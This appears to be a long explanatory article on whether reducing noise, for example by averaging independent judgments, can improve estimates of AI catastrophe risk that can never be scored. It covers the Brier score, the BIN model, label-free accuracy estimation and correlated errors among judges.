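# Can noise reduction improve AI risk estimates that will never be scored?

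## Why some AI risk questions cannot be scored, and the case for reducing noise

Forecasting AI risk means estimating the probability of harms that artificial intelligence might cause, such as human extinction before 2100. Researchers gather these estimates from AI specialists and from superforecasters, people whom tournament organisers selected for top accuracy on earlier short-run questions. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) had the two groups discuss the risks for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about long-run threats from AI, and neither group materially changed the other's view.

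In most forecasting work, events settle disputes like this one. A question resolves when people learn its outcome and can score the forecasts on it. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. In Satopää's weather example in *Bias, Information, Noise*, a 90% forecast of rain scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 when rain falls and (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81 when it does not. Scores range from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). The Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

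Much of the evidence on good forecasting comes from questions that are easy to score. Between 2011 and 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US government research agency, ran geopolitical tournaments with over 500 questions and more than a million forecasts. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) explains that the organisers wanted rapid feedback, so they chose questions that would resolve soon, about events the question writers thought between 10% and 90% likely. Few questions about AI catastrophe meet either condition. Many are unscorable because nobody who could score the forecasts will learn the outcome in time, or ever. One proposed remedy is to reduce noise, the haphazard part of the disagreement between forecasters, by collecting independent judgments, averaging them and checking that they obey the rules of probability.

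### Four reasons a question may go unscored

The most obvious obstacle to scoring is time. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) studied 5-, 10- and 25-year judgments that specialists and generalists had made in 1988 and 1997 on topics such as nuclear proliferation. Tetlock and colleagues analysed the forecasts and wrote up the results in 2022 and 2023, about when the last 25-year forecasts came due. Scoring an estimate for 2100 would take roughly three times as long. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) describe a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Short-run questions resolve quickly but may have little bearing on the catastrophe, while the questions that matter most to policy may take decades to resolve, by which time it may be too late to act.

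Scoring is even harder when the event is rare. If the event has not happened by the deadline, a forecaster who said 1% gets a Brier score of 0.0001 and one who said 10% gets 0.01. But both thought this outcome likely, so it favours the first forecast over the second by odds of only 99 to 90. Tetlock and colleagues note in their 2022 paper that the world may have to wait centuries to learn who is well calibrated on such events, and even then will have only a single run of history to go on. Open Philanthropy notes in *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* that vague wording can also make a forecast impossible to judge afterwards, and that this problem is often worse at long range.

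Extinction raises a separate problem, because nobody would be left to score the forecasts or collect a prize. Forecasts can be scored only if humanity survives, and in that case the Brier score of a forecast p is p², which is lowest, and therefore best, at p = 0. A forecaster who cares only about the prize does best by answering zero, whatever they believe, so the scoring rule is no longer proper. Prediction markets have the same problem, since a contract that pays out on extinction is worthless to whoever holds it.

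Other questions are conditional or counterfactual. For example, forecasters could estimate how likely a catastrophe is if governments halt the training of larger models, and how likely it is if they do not. Only one of those conditions will occur, so at most one of the two forecasts can be scored. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock sketch a tree of such questions, which branches on whether AI is strong at software engineering by 2030 and then on whether annual world economic growth exceeds 15% by 2045. Each of the four paths ends in an illustrative probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2070, ranging from 1% to 20%. Only one path will occur, so three of the four probabilities can never be scored.

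Good conditional forecasts, made with and without a policy, may not show its effect. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, use the example of a mask mandate during the COVID-19 pandemic. Governments are most likely to impose one when deaths are high, so a forecaster may predict more deaths given a mandate even if convinced that the mandate saves lives. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, give the same warning about conditional prediction markets. Similarly, if strict AI laws tend to follow frightening incidents, catastrophe may be more likely given strict laws than without them, even if the laws help. Karger, Monrad and colleagues avoid this problem by asking what would happen if a government adopted the policy immediately, with all else equal. This question isolates the policy's effect, but no outcome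 can ever confirm the answer. They therefore reward forecasters for predicting the median forecast of a separate group, a method they call reciprocal scoring.

Finally, a warning can change the outcome. Suppose a panel puts the chance of some AI accident at 40%, the developer withdraws the system, and no accident follows. The panel scores 0.16, worse than the 0.0025 of a sceptic who said 5%. But the panel had in mind the risk if nobody acted, and it may have been right about that. Karger and colleagues, in their 2022 work on existential risk, separate prediction from preemption for this reason, and say that it would be wrong to celebrate predicting a disaster that could have been averted.

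The question of how likely AI is to cause human extinction this century if governments pass no new safety rules has all of these defects. A high enough estimate might prompt governments to pass such rules.

### The argument from *Noise*

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the decision researcher Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known case for noise reduction in their 2021 book *Noise*. Its opening example, also published in the excerpt *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, compares four teams at a shooting range. One team's shots cluster around the bull's-eye, and another's cluster just as tightly but off to one side. A third team's shots scatter around the centre, and a fourth's are both off-centre and scattered. The consistent offset represents bias, which is error in the same direction across judgments, and the scatter represents noise.

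Kahneman and colleagues then show the targets from the back, with no bull's-eye in view. A viewer can still see which teams' shots are scattered, though not which team is accurate and which is biased. Scatter is therefore measurable even when the true answer is, in their words, "unknown or even unknowable". For example, an observer can record how much physicians disagree about a patient's diagnosis without knowing what ails the patient. In a noise audit, several people in an organisation judge the same cases and someone measures how far apart their judgments are, without needing the correct answers. These gaps can be large. Kahneman and colleagues cite software developers who estimated the completion time of the same task on two separate days and gave figures that differed by 71% on average. They also cite a study of asylum cases randomly assigned to judges, in which one judge admitted 5%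 of applicants and another 88%.

Scatter matters because it adds to error by a fixed formula. Take a set of judgments x with mean m, and let t be the true value. Then

average of (x − t)² = (m − t)² + average of (x − m)²

The left side is the mean squared error. On the right, the first term is the square of the bias and the second is the square of the standard deviation of the judgments. Hai-Jew (2023), in *Book review*, quotes the book's shorter form, in which mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared. The formula is exact because deviations from a mean sum to zero, so the cross term drops out. Kahneman and colleagues infer from it that an organisation gains as much from reducing noise as from reducing bias by the same amount, and should give the two equal priority. They also offer a rule of thumb, reproduced in *Noise vs Bias* (2023), a reader's notes on the book. When judgments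 follow a bell curve, bias and noise contribute equally if 84% of the judgments lie on the same side of the truth, and below that share noise is the larger problem. On an AI catastrophe question, nobody can count how many judgments lie on each side of the truth, so the rule cannot be used to tell whether bias or noise is larger.

The easiest way to reduce noise is to average several judgments of the same case, so that their errors partly offset one another. Errors on different cases do not offset one another. If a harsh judge wrongly refuses one applicant, it doesn't help that applicant when a lenient judge wrongly admits another. Averaging also requires the judges to be independent, and Kahneman and colleagues say organisations routinely lose that independence in meetings, where people hear each other's opinions before forming their own. They advise collecting the judgments first and combining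 them afterwards.

The book also covers judgments that nobody will ever check, including long-term forecasts. People can assess these only by the quality of the thinking behind them. The book treats a one-off judgment as a recurrent judgment made only once, so practices that improve repeated judgments should improve it too. These practices, which the book calls decision hygiene, include starting from the base rate, which is how often events of a given class happen, and splitting a problem into parts that people judge separately. A panel on AI risk could adopt most of them now.

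The weak point is the evidence that a process is good. Researchers have tested processes on questions that resolved, mostly within months and mostly about fairly ordinary events. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, who helped build the most successful of these processes, acknowledge that it is unclear how much such processes improve judgments of rare, high-impact events, and they see sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit to fall toward zero as events become rarer. In passages that Hai-Jew cites, *Noise* also acknowledges that some strategies for reducing noise might introduce new errors, and occasionally even a systematic bias.

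### Five judges and a guaranteed gain

Averaging can help even when there is no outcome to score estimates against. For example, if five judges put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 2, 5, 5, 10 and 28 percent, their mean is 10 percent.

| Forecast | Brier score if no catastrophe comes | Brier score if it comes |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0004 | 0.9604 |
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
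| 10% | 0.0100 | 0.8100 |
| 28% | 0.0784 | 0.5184 |
| Average of the five scores | 0.0188 | 0.8188 |
| Score of the mean forecast, 10% | 0.0100 | 0.8100 |

The mean forecast beats the average judge by 0.0088 in both columns. By the error equation, this gain equals the squared standard deviation of the five estimates, which does not depend on the outcome. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) prove the general result in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*. Under the quadratic score, of which the Brier score is a version, averaging the experts' forecasts is certain to improve on picking an expert at random, by the same margin whatever happens. The panel can therefore be sure of its 0.0088 gain before the outcome is known. The guarantee holds even for extinction, after which nobody could score the forecasts. For a counterfactual, it assumes that there is a fact about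 what would have happened, because the error equation measures error from a true value.

Averaging the forecasts improves on the average judge, but some judges will do better than the mean. If no catastrophe occurs, the three lowest forecasters will all outscore it, and if one does occur, the judge who forecast 28% will. Averaging removes nearly half of the average judge's error if there is no catastrophe and about 1% if there is one.

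The gain from averaging also doesn't depend on whether the estimates are high or low. If we add 30 points to every estimate, they become 32, 35, 35, 40 and 58 percent. They are exactly as far apart as before, so averaging gives the same gain of 0.0088, but the panel's answer is now 40% instead of 10%. Both panels have the same guaranteed gain, yet their answers cannot both be close to the truth. If the judges all read the same reports and made the same assumptions, averaging does not reduce any error they took from them, and nobody can detect that shared error from the spread of the estimates.

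### When disagreement carries information

In the error equation, "noise" covers every difference between the judges. That is too broad for deciding whether a panel should want less of it. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) defines noise more strictly, as variation unrelated to the outcome, and treats variation that moves with the outcome as information. "Spread" is a neutral word for the variation an observer can see before anyone knows which kind it is.

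In their example, a researcher tosses a fair coin twice while forecasters estimate the chance of two heads. Without more information, the right answer is 25%. A forecaster who learns the result of the first toss will say 0% after a tail and 50% after a head. Another forecaster learns the result of an unrelated toss, mistakes it for the real one, and also alternates between 0% and 50%. Over many rounds, the two sets of forecasts have the same mean and the same spread, but the average Brier score is 0.125 for the forecaster who saw the real toss and 0.25 for the one who saw the unrelated toss. Someone who says 25% every time averages 0.1875. Pulling the forecasts back toward 25% would therefore help the misled forecaster and harm the informed one.

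The judge at 28% may have seen test results that the others have not, or she may have read an alarming story that morning. Averaging improves on the average judge in both cases, but if she is the informed one, the mean dilutes the best evidence on the panel. On ordinary questions, scores across many forecasts would eventually show which is true. Satopää and colleagues call even separating noise from bias for a single event "difficult, arguably impossible".

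So the guaranteed gain is small compared with the error that may remain. Evidence is needed on a harder question, which is whether reducing the spread of estimates on an AI question that will never resolve also brings them closer to the truth or only makes the judges agree more.

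## What can be learned about bias, information and noise without outcomes

Whether disagreement about an AI risk is noise or information depends on how it relates to the outcome. Satopää and colleagues built the BIN model (for bias, information and noise) on that idea, to estimate how much each of the three contributes to a group's forecasting errors. Some of the best evidence that reducing noise makes forecasts more accurate comes from this model. But it needs forecasts of many events and their outcomes, and the forecasts alone are not enough to produce most of its estimates.

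### How the BIN model works

In the coin-toss game, the forecaster who saw a real toss and the one misled by an unrelated toss both alternate between 0% and 50%, so their forecasts have the same variance, 0.0625. Satopää and colleagues distinguish them by the covariance between forecasts and outcomes, which measures how far the two move together. The informed forecaster's covariance is also 0.0625, and because it equals the variance, all the variation in those forecasts is information. The misled forecaster's covariance is zero, so all the variation is noise.

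Most forecasters have some of each. Suppose the researcher reports two tosses, only one of which affects the outcome, and the forecaster says 100% if both are heads and 0% otherwise. His forecasts have a variance of 0.1875 and a covariance with the outcome of 0.0625. The difference, 0.125, is noise. Bias arises when a forecaster is wrong about the coin. Someone who thinks it lands heads 60% of the time, and who learns nothing about the tosses, says 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% in every round. His forecasts are all 11 points too high and contain no noise.

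The forecaster who heard one real toss and one irrelevant one says 100% in a quarter of the rounds and 0% in the rest. So does a forecaster who heard both real tosses. The first is wrong in a quarter of the rounds and the second is never wrong, but someone who had only a list of their forecasts could not tell them apart.

For real events, the model replaces the coin with a hidden variable, Z*, which is the sum of all past and future signals that bear on the event. The event happens if Z* is above zero. Across events, Z* follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance 1, so the base rate is Φ(μ), the share of a standard bell curve that lies below μ. In the tournament data, μ was about −0.88, for a base rate of 19%.

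A judge never sees Z*. She picks up some relevant signals and some irrelevant ones, and together they form her reading of the event, Z. The model defines its three components by comparing Z with Z*:

- Bias: b = mean of Z − mean of Z*
- Information: γ = covariance of Z and Z*
- Noise: δ = variance of Z − γ

Information runs from 0, for a reading that has nothing to do with the event, to 1, for complete knowledge of Z*. Noise has no upper limit. The judge turns her reading into a probability by the formula

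p = Φ(Z / √(1 − γ))

Z* has variance 1 and her information accounts for γ of it, so the divisor, √(1 − γ), is the standard deviation of the part she doesn't know. For example, a judge with information of 0.36 and a reading of −0.8 forecasts Φ(−0.8 / 0.8) = Φ(−1), or about 16%.

The formula assumes that judges believe their own readings to be free of bias and noise. Without this assumption, Satopää and colleagues could not separate the components even with outcomes. A judge who knew how noisy her reading was would pull her forecast back toward the base rate, and her forecasts would then look exactly like those of a noise-free judge with information of γ² / (γ + δ). For example, if her information were 0.4 and her noise 0.2, the noise-free judge's information would be about 0.27. "Noise" in this model therefore means only the noise that judges have not corrected for.

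Satopää and colleagues also assume that the members of a group have the same expected bias, information and noise, and that the events are independent draws from one class. They tested the method on simulated forecasts with known parameters. With 100 questions, the typical error in estimating a parameter was always below 0.14 and usually well below 0.05. They also ran a pilot experiment in which people predicted how computer programs would play a repeated game of cooperation and betrayal. Some forecasters saw extra rounds, some saw rounds with moves flipped at random, and some saw cooperation changed to betrayal but never the reverse. The model's estimates reflected the added information, noise and bias. So the model works well when outcomes are known.

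### Where the tournament gains came from

The main data come from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that entered the US government's geopolitical forecasting tournaments of 2011 to 2015 with thousands of volunteer forecasters. Satopää and colleagues used only yes/no questions that were open for 180 days or less, such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011. They worded every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo, and their main analysis uses each forecaster's estimate as of 30 days before the question resolved.

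The project tried three ways of improving forecasts. Training was a tutorial on probability that covered base rates, averaging and common biases such as overconfidence. Teaming let forecasters debate one another's predictions online before each gave a final forecast. Tracking put the top 2% of each year's forecasters, the superforecasters, into teams of their own. The researchers assigned training and teaming at random but selected superforecasters by performance. In the table, each percentage is a share of the Brier score that the model predicts for the comparison group.

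| Comparison | Questions | Actual Brier score | Gain from less bias | Gain from more information | Gain from less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals: untrained to trained | 191 | 0.21 to 0.19 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Teams: untrained to trained | 87 | 0.18 to 0.16 | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Untrained: individuals to teams | 87 | 0.22 to 0.18 | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Trained: individuals to teams | 191 | 0.19 to 0.14 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
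| Trained teams to superforecasters | 140 | 0.14 to 0.08 | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |
| Untrained individuals to superforecasters | 140 | 0.19 to 0.08 | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% |

Noise reduction was the largest source of improvement in all six comparisons, accounting for more than 80% of the gain from training and 45% to 60% of the gain from teaming and tracking. The training result surprised the researchers, who had designed the tutorial to reduce biases such as neglect of base rates. Among individuals, the tutorial left bias almost unchanged (0.46 before, 0.45 after) and added no information, but it reduced noise from 0.91 to 0.70. Satopää and colleagues suspect that it taught people to turn vague hunches into numbers more consistently.

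The split depends partly on a convention, because bias, information and noise interact and the credit each one gets depends on the order in which the analyst changes them. Satopää and colleagues illustrate this with a group that has no information and so much noise that it says 0% or 100% at random, for a Brier score of 0.5. Suppose an intervention makes the group perfect. If the analyst adds full information first, the noise keeps the forecasts random and the score stays at 0.5, so noise reduction gets all the credit. If the analyst removes the noise first, the group says 50% every time and scores 0.25, so noise and information each get half. Satopää and colleagues average over all possible orders, which in this case gives noise three quarters of the credit. That rule is reasonable, but another would have produced different percentages.

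They also accept that the noise term could absorb systematic effects that the model leaves out. The tracking result is harder to interpret because the project chose superforecasters for their low Brier scores, and very noisy forecasters could hardly have qualified. For AI risk, the difference between these questions and questions about a catastrophe matters more. The analysis covers forecasts made one to 60 days before resolution, on events with a base rate of about one in five. Within that window, teaming reduced bias more at longer horizons and added information mainly in the last weeks. Nobody can infer from these data how the two effects would compare over several decades.

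### Removing the outcomes

Satopää and colleagues do not carry out the calculation that follows, but it uses only their formulas. Take a set of forecasts and convert each probability p back to its position on the bell curve, Φ⁻¹(p), which statisticians call its probit. A forecast of 50% has a probit of 0, and a forecast of 16% has a probit of about −1. By the forecast formula, the probit equals Z / √(1 − γ). Over many events, the probits therefore have

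mean = (μ + b) / √(1 − γ)

variance = (γ + δ) / (1 − γ)

Someone with the forecasts but no outcomes can calculate both left-hand sides, but the right-hand sides contain four unknowns. For example, any of the panels below could have produced a variance of 1. The last column gives the Brier score that the paper's formula predicts for each panel, assuming a 50% base rate and no bias.

| Information | Noise | Variance of the probits | Expected Brier score |
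|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.28 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.17 |

The four panels' forecasts have the same mean and spread, yet one panel scores twice as badly as another. Always forecasting 50% would score 0.25. If an organiser pulled every forecast to 50%, the panels with information of 0 and 0.2 would therefore improve, and the panels with 0.4 and 0.5 would get worse. She cannot tell from the forecasts alone which panel she has.

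The mean has the same problem, because it depends on μ and b only through their sum. Suppose the observer somehow knew γ and worked out that the sum was −1.64. The base rate could then be 5% with no bias, 1% with a bias of +0.68, or 20% with a bias of −0.80. The tournament estimates offer little help in choosing among these. The superforecasters' estimated bias was slightly below zero, while the other groups overestimated change, with biases of roughly 0.2 to 0.5. Applying that range to AI catastrophe would mean assuming that people misjudge human extinction the same way they misjudge changes in bond yields.

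When several judges forecast the same events, the observer can also measure how much their forecasts move together. If ρ is the covariance between two judges' readings, the observer sees ρ / (1 − γ) on the probit scale, which adds one equation but also one unknown. Satopää and colleagues note that these covariances "can stem from shared information or noise". Forecasts can move together because the judges all know something true or because they have all read the same misleading article.

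The covariance between judges does rule out some possibilities. In a very large panel, the parts of the readings specific to single judges average out, so the average reading has variance ρ and still has covariance γ with Z*. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so γ cannot exceed √ρ. Suppose the probits have variance 1 and a covariance between judges of 0.3. The noise-free panel in the table would then have ρ = 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, but it would need at least 0.25. The observer can therefore reject that panel, though not the other three. Information could lie anywhere between 0 and about 0.42, so the covariance limits how much information the panel could have but doesn't show that it has any.

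There are five unknowns (μ, b, γ, δ and ρ), but an observer can measure only three quantities from forecasts alone. Outcomes supply the other two, because the frequency of the events gives the base rate and the covariance between forecasts and outcomes gives the information. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) makes the point that bias is defined relative to the base rate, which nobody can estimate without outcome data.

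Satopää and colleagues argue in their 2021 paper that a researcher can measure bias, information and noise by pooling forecasts of many unique events. They are answering critics who object that no one can judge a forecast of a unique event, and they grant much of that objection. The statistician Nate Silver gave Hillary Clinton a 70% chance of winning the 2016 US presidential election, and they say nobody will ever know whether that figure was wrong or, if it was, whether bias or noise was the cause. Pooling works for a forecasting tournament, but not for a set of AI catastrophe questions, because the pooled events would have no outcomes.

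### What extreme disagreement can establish

Very wide disagreement is an exception, because information alone can't produce it. In a large panel with no noise, the variance of the probits on a single question is (γ − ρ) / (1 − γ). Since ρ is at least γ², this variance is at most γ, which is less than 1. A variance well above 1 is therefore a sign of noise. Satopää and colleagues likewise say in the 2022 paper that extreme levels of disagreement "are only possible in the presence of noise".

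The five judges who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2, 5, 5, 10 and 28 percent have probits with a variance of about 0.3, far below the limit of 1.25 for a panel of five. Information alone could explain all of their disagreement, and so could noise alone. If the estimates were 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 50 percent, the variance would be about 2.2, and the observer could be fairly confident that some of it was noise. She still couldn't tell which judges were noisy, or whether the truth was nearer to 0.01 or 50 percent.

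Satopää uses this limit in a method for combining forecasts on a single question. *Regularized Aggregation of One-Off Probability Predictions* describes the method, which attributes excess disagreement to noise and treats part of the rest as differing evidence. Because it has so little data, the method assumes that the judges have no bias. It also requires a common prior, a probability that reflects what the judges all know, and it usually moves the average away from that prior. The tournament forecasters had not reported priors, so the 2022 paper used 50%. If a panel's average on an AI catastrophe question were 10%, a prior of 50% would tend to lower it and a prior of 1% would tend to raise it. The right prior can't be determined from the forecasts.

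An organiser can learn more about noise by asking the same judge the same question twice. If a judge says 5% on Monday and 20% on Friday and has learned nothing in between, the change is noise. Repeating this with many judges would give a minimum figure for noise without any outcomes. It would miss noise that persists between the two answers, such as a habit of giving high numbers or an impression left by a film.

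### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Some statisticians and computer scientists claim they can estimate how accurate judges are from the judges' answers alone, which the argument so far suggests is impossible. The idea goes back to Dawid and Skene, who used it on doctors' judgments. *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels* (2012) describes the standard procedure, in which a computer treats the right answers as unknowns and estimates them together with each judge's error rates. The computer starts with a guess at the right answers, usually the majority's. It scores every judge against the guess, gives more weight to those who score better, revises the guess, and repeats until the estimates settle. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, warn that the procedure can settle on a poor solution if the first guess is poor.

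With three judges, ordinary algebra is enough. Suppose three judges answer the same long list of yes/no questions, half of which have the answer "yes", and every pair of judges agrees on 68% of them. Assume that they are equally accurate, that each is as good on "yes" questions as on "no" questions, and that their errors are independent. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right with probability r, then

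r² + (1 − r)² = 0.68

The equation has two solutions, r = 0.8 (0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68) and r = 0.2 (0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68), so each judge is right either 80% or 20% of the time. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, extend this to three judges of unequal skill, whose pairwise agreement rates give three equations for their three error rates. They point out that replacing every error rate e with 1 − e leaves the agreement rates unchanged, so to get a single answer they assume that every judge does better than chance.

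Parisi and colleagues use the covariances between judges' answers to rank the judges by skill. They too find that the ranking could be reversed, and they rule this out by assuming that most judges do better than random. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, estimate the accuracies themselves. Corrada-Emmanuel (2023), in *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data*, argues that Platanios and colleagues' exact solution for independent judges contains a mathematical mistake. The dispute does not affect the example above, where the judges are equally accurate on both kinds of question. Corrada-Emmanuel's own solution also leaves two candidate answers.

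These methods can work well. Platanios and colleagues tested theirs on computer programs that sorted noun phrases into categories such as "river" or "fruit", with about 20,000 examples in each category. They estimated the programs' error rates only from how often the programs agreed, and checked the estimates against the known answers. Estimates that assumed independent errors were off by 2.8 percentage points on average, and some were impossible. Allowing for dependent errors reduced the average miss to about half a point. The average miss was 4.4 points on a harder task, in which eight programs used brain scans to tell which passage of a novel someone was reading.

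To allow for dependence between judges' errors, Platanios and colleagues had to add another assumption. Three judges have seven unknown error rates (one for each judge, one for each pair erring together and one for all three erring together) but only four rates of agreement. With any number of judges, the unknown error rates outnumber the agreement rates by the number of judges. Platanios and colleagues therefore chose the solution in which the errors are as close to independent as the data allow. This solution was nearly right for their noun phrases, but they knew that only because they had the correct answers.

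### When judges share a source

Suppose instead that the three judges all rely on the same report, and that each departs from it independently on 20% of the questions. Every pair will again agree on 68% of them, however accurate the report is. The judges will be right 80% of the time if the report is always right, but only half the time if the report is right half the time. The agreement equations give 80% in both cases because they measure how often the judges follow the report. Choosing the solution with the least dependence would not help, since the false solution has none. Parisi and colleagues analyse a related case, a "cartel" of judges who pursue a different target. Their method can withstand a small cartel, but if the whole panel belongs to it, the method ranks the judges by how closely they follow the cartel's target.

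Judges' answers sometimes show that their errors are not independent. For example, if two judges each agree with a third on 70% of questions but agree with each other on only 40%, solving the equations requires the square root of a negative number, which independent errors would rule out. Corrada-Emmanuel uses failures of this kind to reject groups of judges whose errors are too closely related, and some of the groups that pass give estimates within about 1% of the truth. He contrasts this with scoring everyone against the majority's answers, which always produces a plausible figure and no warning. But small correlations still cause problems for his method, and it would not detect judges who all follow one report.

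Shared errors are common where researchers can check for them. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten judges, each a language model or a model-and-prompt combination, pick the better of two responses on pairs with known answers. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21. By the usual formula, n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation), ten such judges provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Three of the strongest models, from different companies, were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that errors are more alike among more accurate models and among models from the same developer, so picking more accurate judges doesn't guarantee more independent ones.

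### Why a one-off catastrophe does not qualify

The agreement methods need many questions, independent errors and a majority that does better than chance. An AI catastrophe is a single event, so there are no repeated answers from which to calculate an agreement rate. An organiser could add other questions, but the methods would then estimate the judges' average accuracy over the whole list, and the judges may be less accurate on the catastrophe question than on the rest.

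Adding only other catastrophe questions is a problem because catastrophes are rare. In Parisi and colleagues' formula, the covariance between two judges is proportional to 1 − d², where d is the difference between the share of questions whose answer is "yes" and the share whose answer is "no". This factor is 1 if the two shares are equal, but about 0.04 if only 1% of the answers are "yes". In the 1% case, with judges who were right 80% of the time on both kinds of question, the organiser would need nearly 9,000 questions to reduce the sampling error of the covariance to half the size of the covariance itself.

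The methods also need yes-or-no answers, but forecasters give probabilities. If an organiser counted every forecast below 50% as "no", all five judges in the panel above would say "no" to the catastrophe, and probably to most questions like it. Three judges who said "no" to everything would always agree, so the equations would give each of them an accuracy of either 100% or 0%, even though their answers would be the same whether or not a catastrophe was coming.

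People who study AI risk are unlikely to make independent errors, because they read many of the same papers and often know each other. Collecting their estimates separately stops them from copying one another's numbers, but it doesn't remove the influence of what they had already read. Nobody can check that most of them do better than chance, either. Parisi and colleagues measure this by averaging a judge's success rate on "yes" cases with her success rate on "no" cases, and there has never been a "yes" case of human extinction.

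Hossain and colleagues recommend testing judges on a small set of items with trusted answers to learn how accurate they are and which mistakes they share. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, add a check that needs no answers, since judgments that break a logical rule must contain at least one error. A panel on AI risk could use both, with short-run AI questions as the trusted set. The trusted questions would reveal errors that the judges share about next year's AI systems. But the judges could share a different error about extinction, even if their estimates obey all the rules of probability.

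## What averaging does to one unscored estimate

Averaging reduces the errors that judges make separately, but not the errors they share. The panel that put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2, 5, 5, 10 and 28 percent is certain to gain some accuracy by averaging, but averaging won't remove an error common to all five. How much error remains depends on how similar the judges' errors are.

### How shared error limits an average

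Suppose each judge's error has a standard deviation of s, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r. An error here is the gap between a judge's estimate and the one a perfect reasoner would reach from all the available evidence. If the errors average zero over many questions, the mean of n judges has an error variance of

s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

The variance of the summed errors contains n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of r × s². Taking the mean divides this total by n², which gives s² × (r + (1 − r)/n). As the panel grows, (1 − r)/n shrinks toward zero but r does not change, so even a very large panel has an error variance of about r × s².

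A panel of m independent judges would have an error variance of s²/m. Setting the two expressions equal gives m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r), the formula that Hossain and colleagues applied to language models. With r = 0.3, one hundred judges are equivalent to 100/30.7, or about 3.3, independent judges, and another 900 would add less than a tenth of an independent judge. Clemen and Winkler (1985) worked out this equivalence in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. In *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) call the result surprising because one more correlated expert usually adds very little.

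| Error correlation r | Worth of 5 judges | Worth of 10 judges | Worth of 100 judges | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Economists can measure r because growth and inflation figures are eventually published. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, used the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has had about 40 participants a quarter since 1990. They repeatedly drew random groups of up to 20 forecasters, averaged each group's forecasts and compared the squared errors. For growth one quarter ahead, r was about 0.8. The average of five forecasters had 84% of a single forecaster's squared error, and fifteen had 82%. For inflation, r was about 0.6, and the figures were 66% and 61%. They also prove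 that the formula holds even when some pairs of judges are more correlated than others, as long as the panel's errors average zero and r stands for the average covariance divided by the average variance.

Nobody can calculate r for AI catastrophe, because nobody knows the errors, but we can still ask what makes judges' opinions correlate. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, treat each opinion as a weighted average of pieces of evidence, plus random error. Two judges who weigh the same evidence in the same way differ only by random error. If the variance of that error is a quarter of the variance of the weighted average, their opinions correlate at 1/1.25 = 0.8. If the judges each read only one report, and not the same one, their correlation is the correlation between the two reports multiplied by 0.8. Reports that correlate at 0.9 give 0.72, so reading different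 reports lowers the correlation only slightly when the reports repeat one another.

Measured correlations between experts are often high. Broomell and Budescu cite 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. But these can't be used as r, because they are correlations between answers, and good judges agree partly because they are right.

### Why close agreement can mislead

The shared part of the judges' errors has a variance of r × s², and the separate part has a variance of (1 − r) × s². Someone comparing the estimates sees only the separate part, because a shared error moves every estimate the same way. With many judges, the visible spread is about s√(1 − r) and the typical error of the average is about s√r. If s is 10 percentage points:

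| Error correlation r | Visible spread of the estimates | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5 points | 3.2 points |
| 0.5 | 7.1 points | 7.1 points |
| 0.9 | 3.2 points | 9.5 points |

The panel that agrees most closely has the least accurate average. A statistician who treated 100 such judges as independent would divide the spread of 3.2 points by √100 and report a margin of about 0.3 points, when the typical error is 30 times as large. But 0.3 would be correct if the judges were each off by only 3.2 points and their errors were independent, which could produce the same spread.

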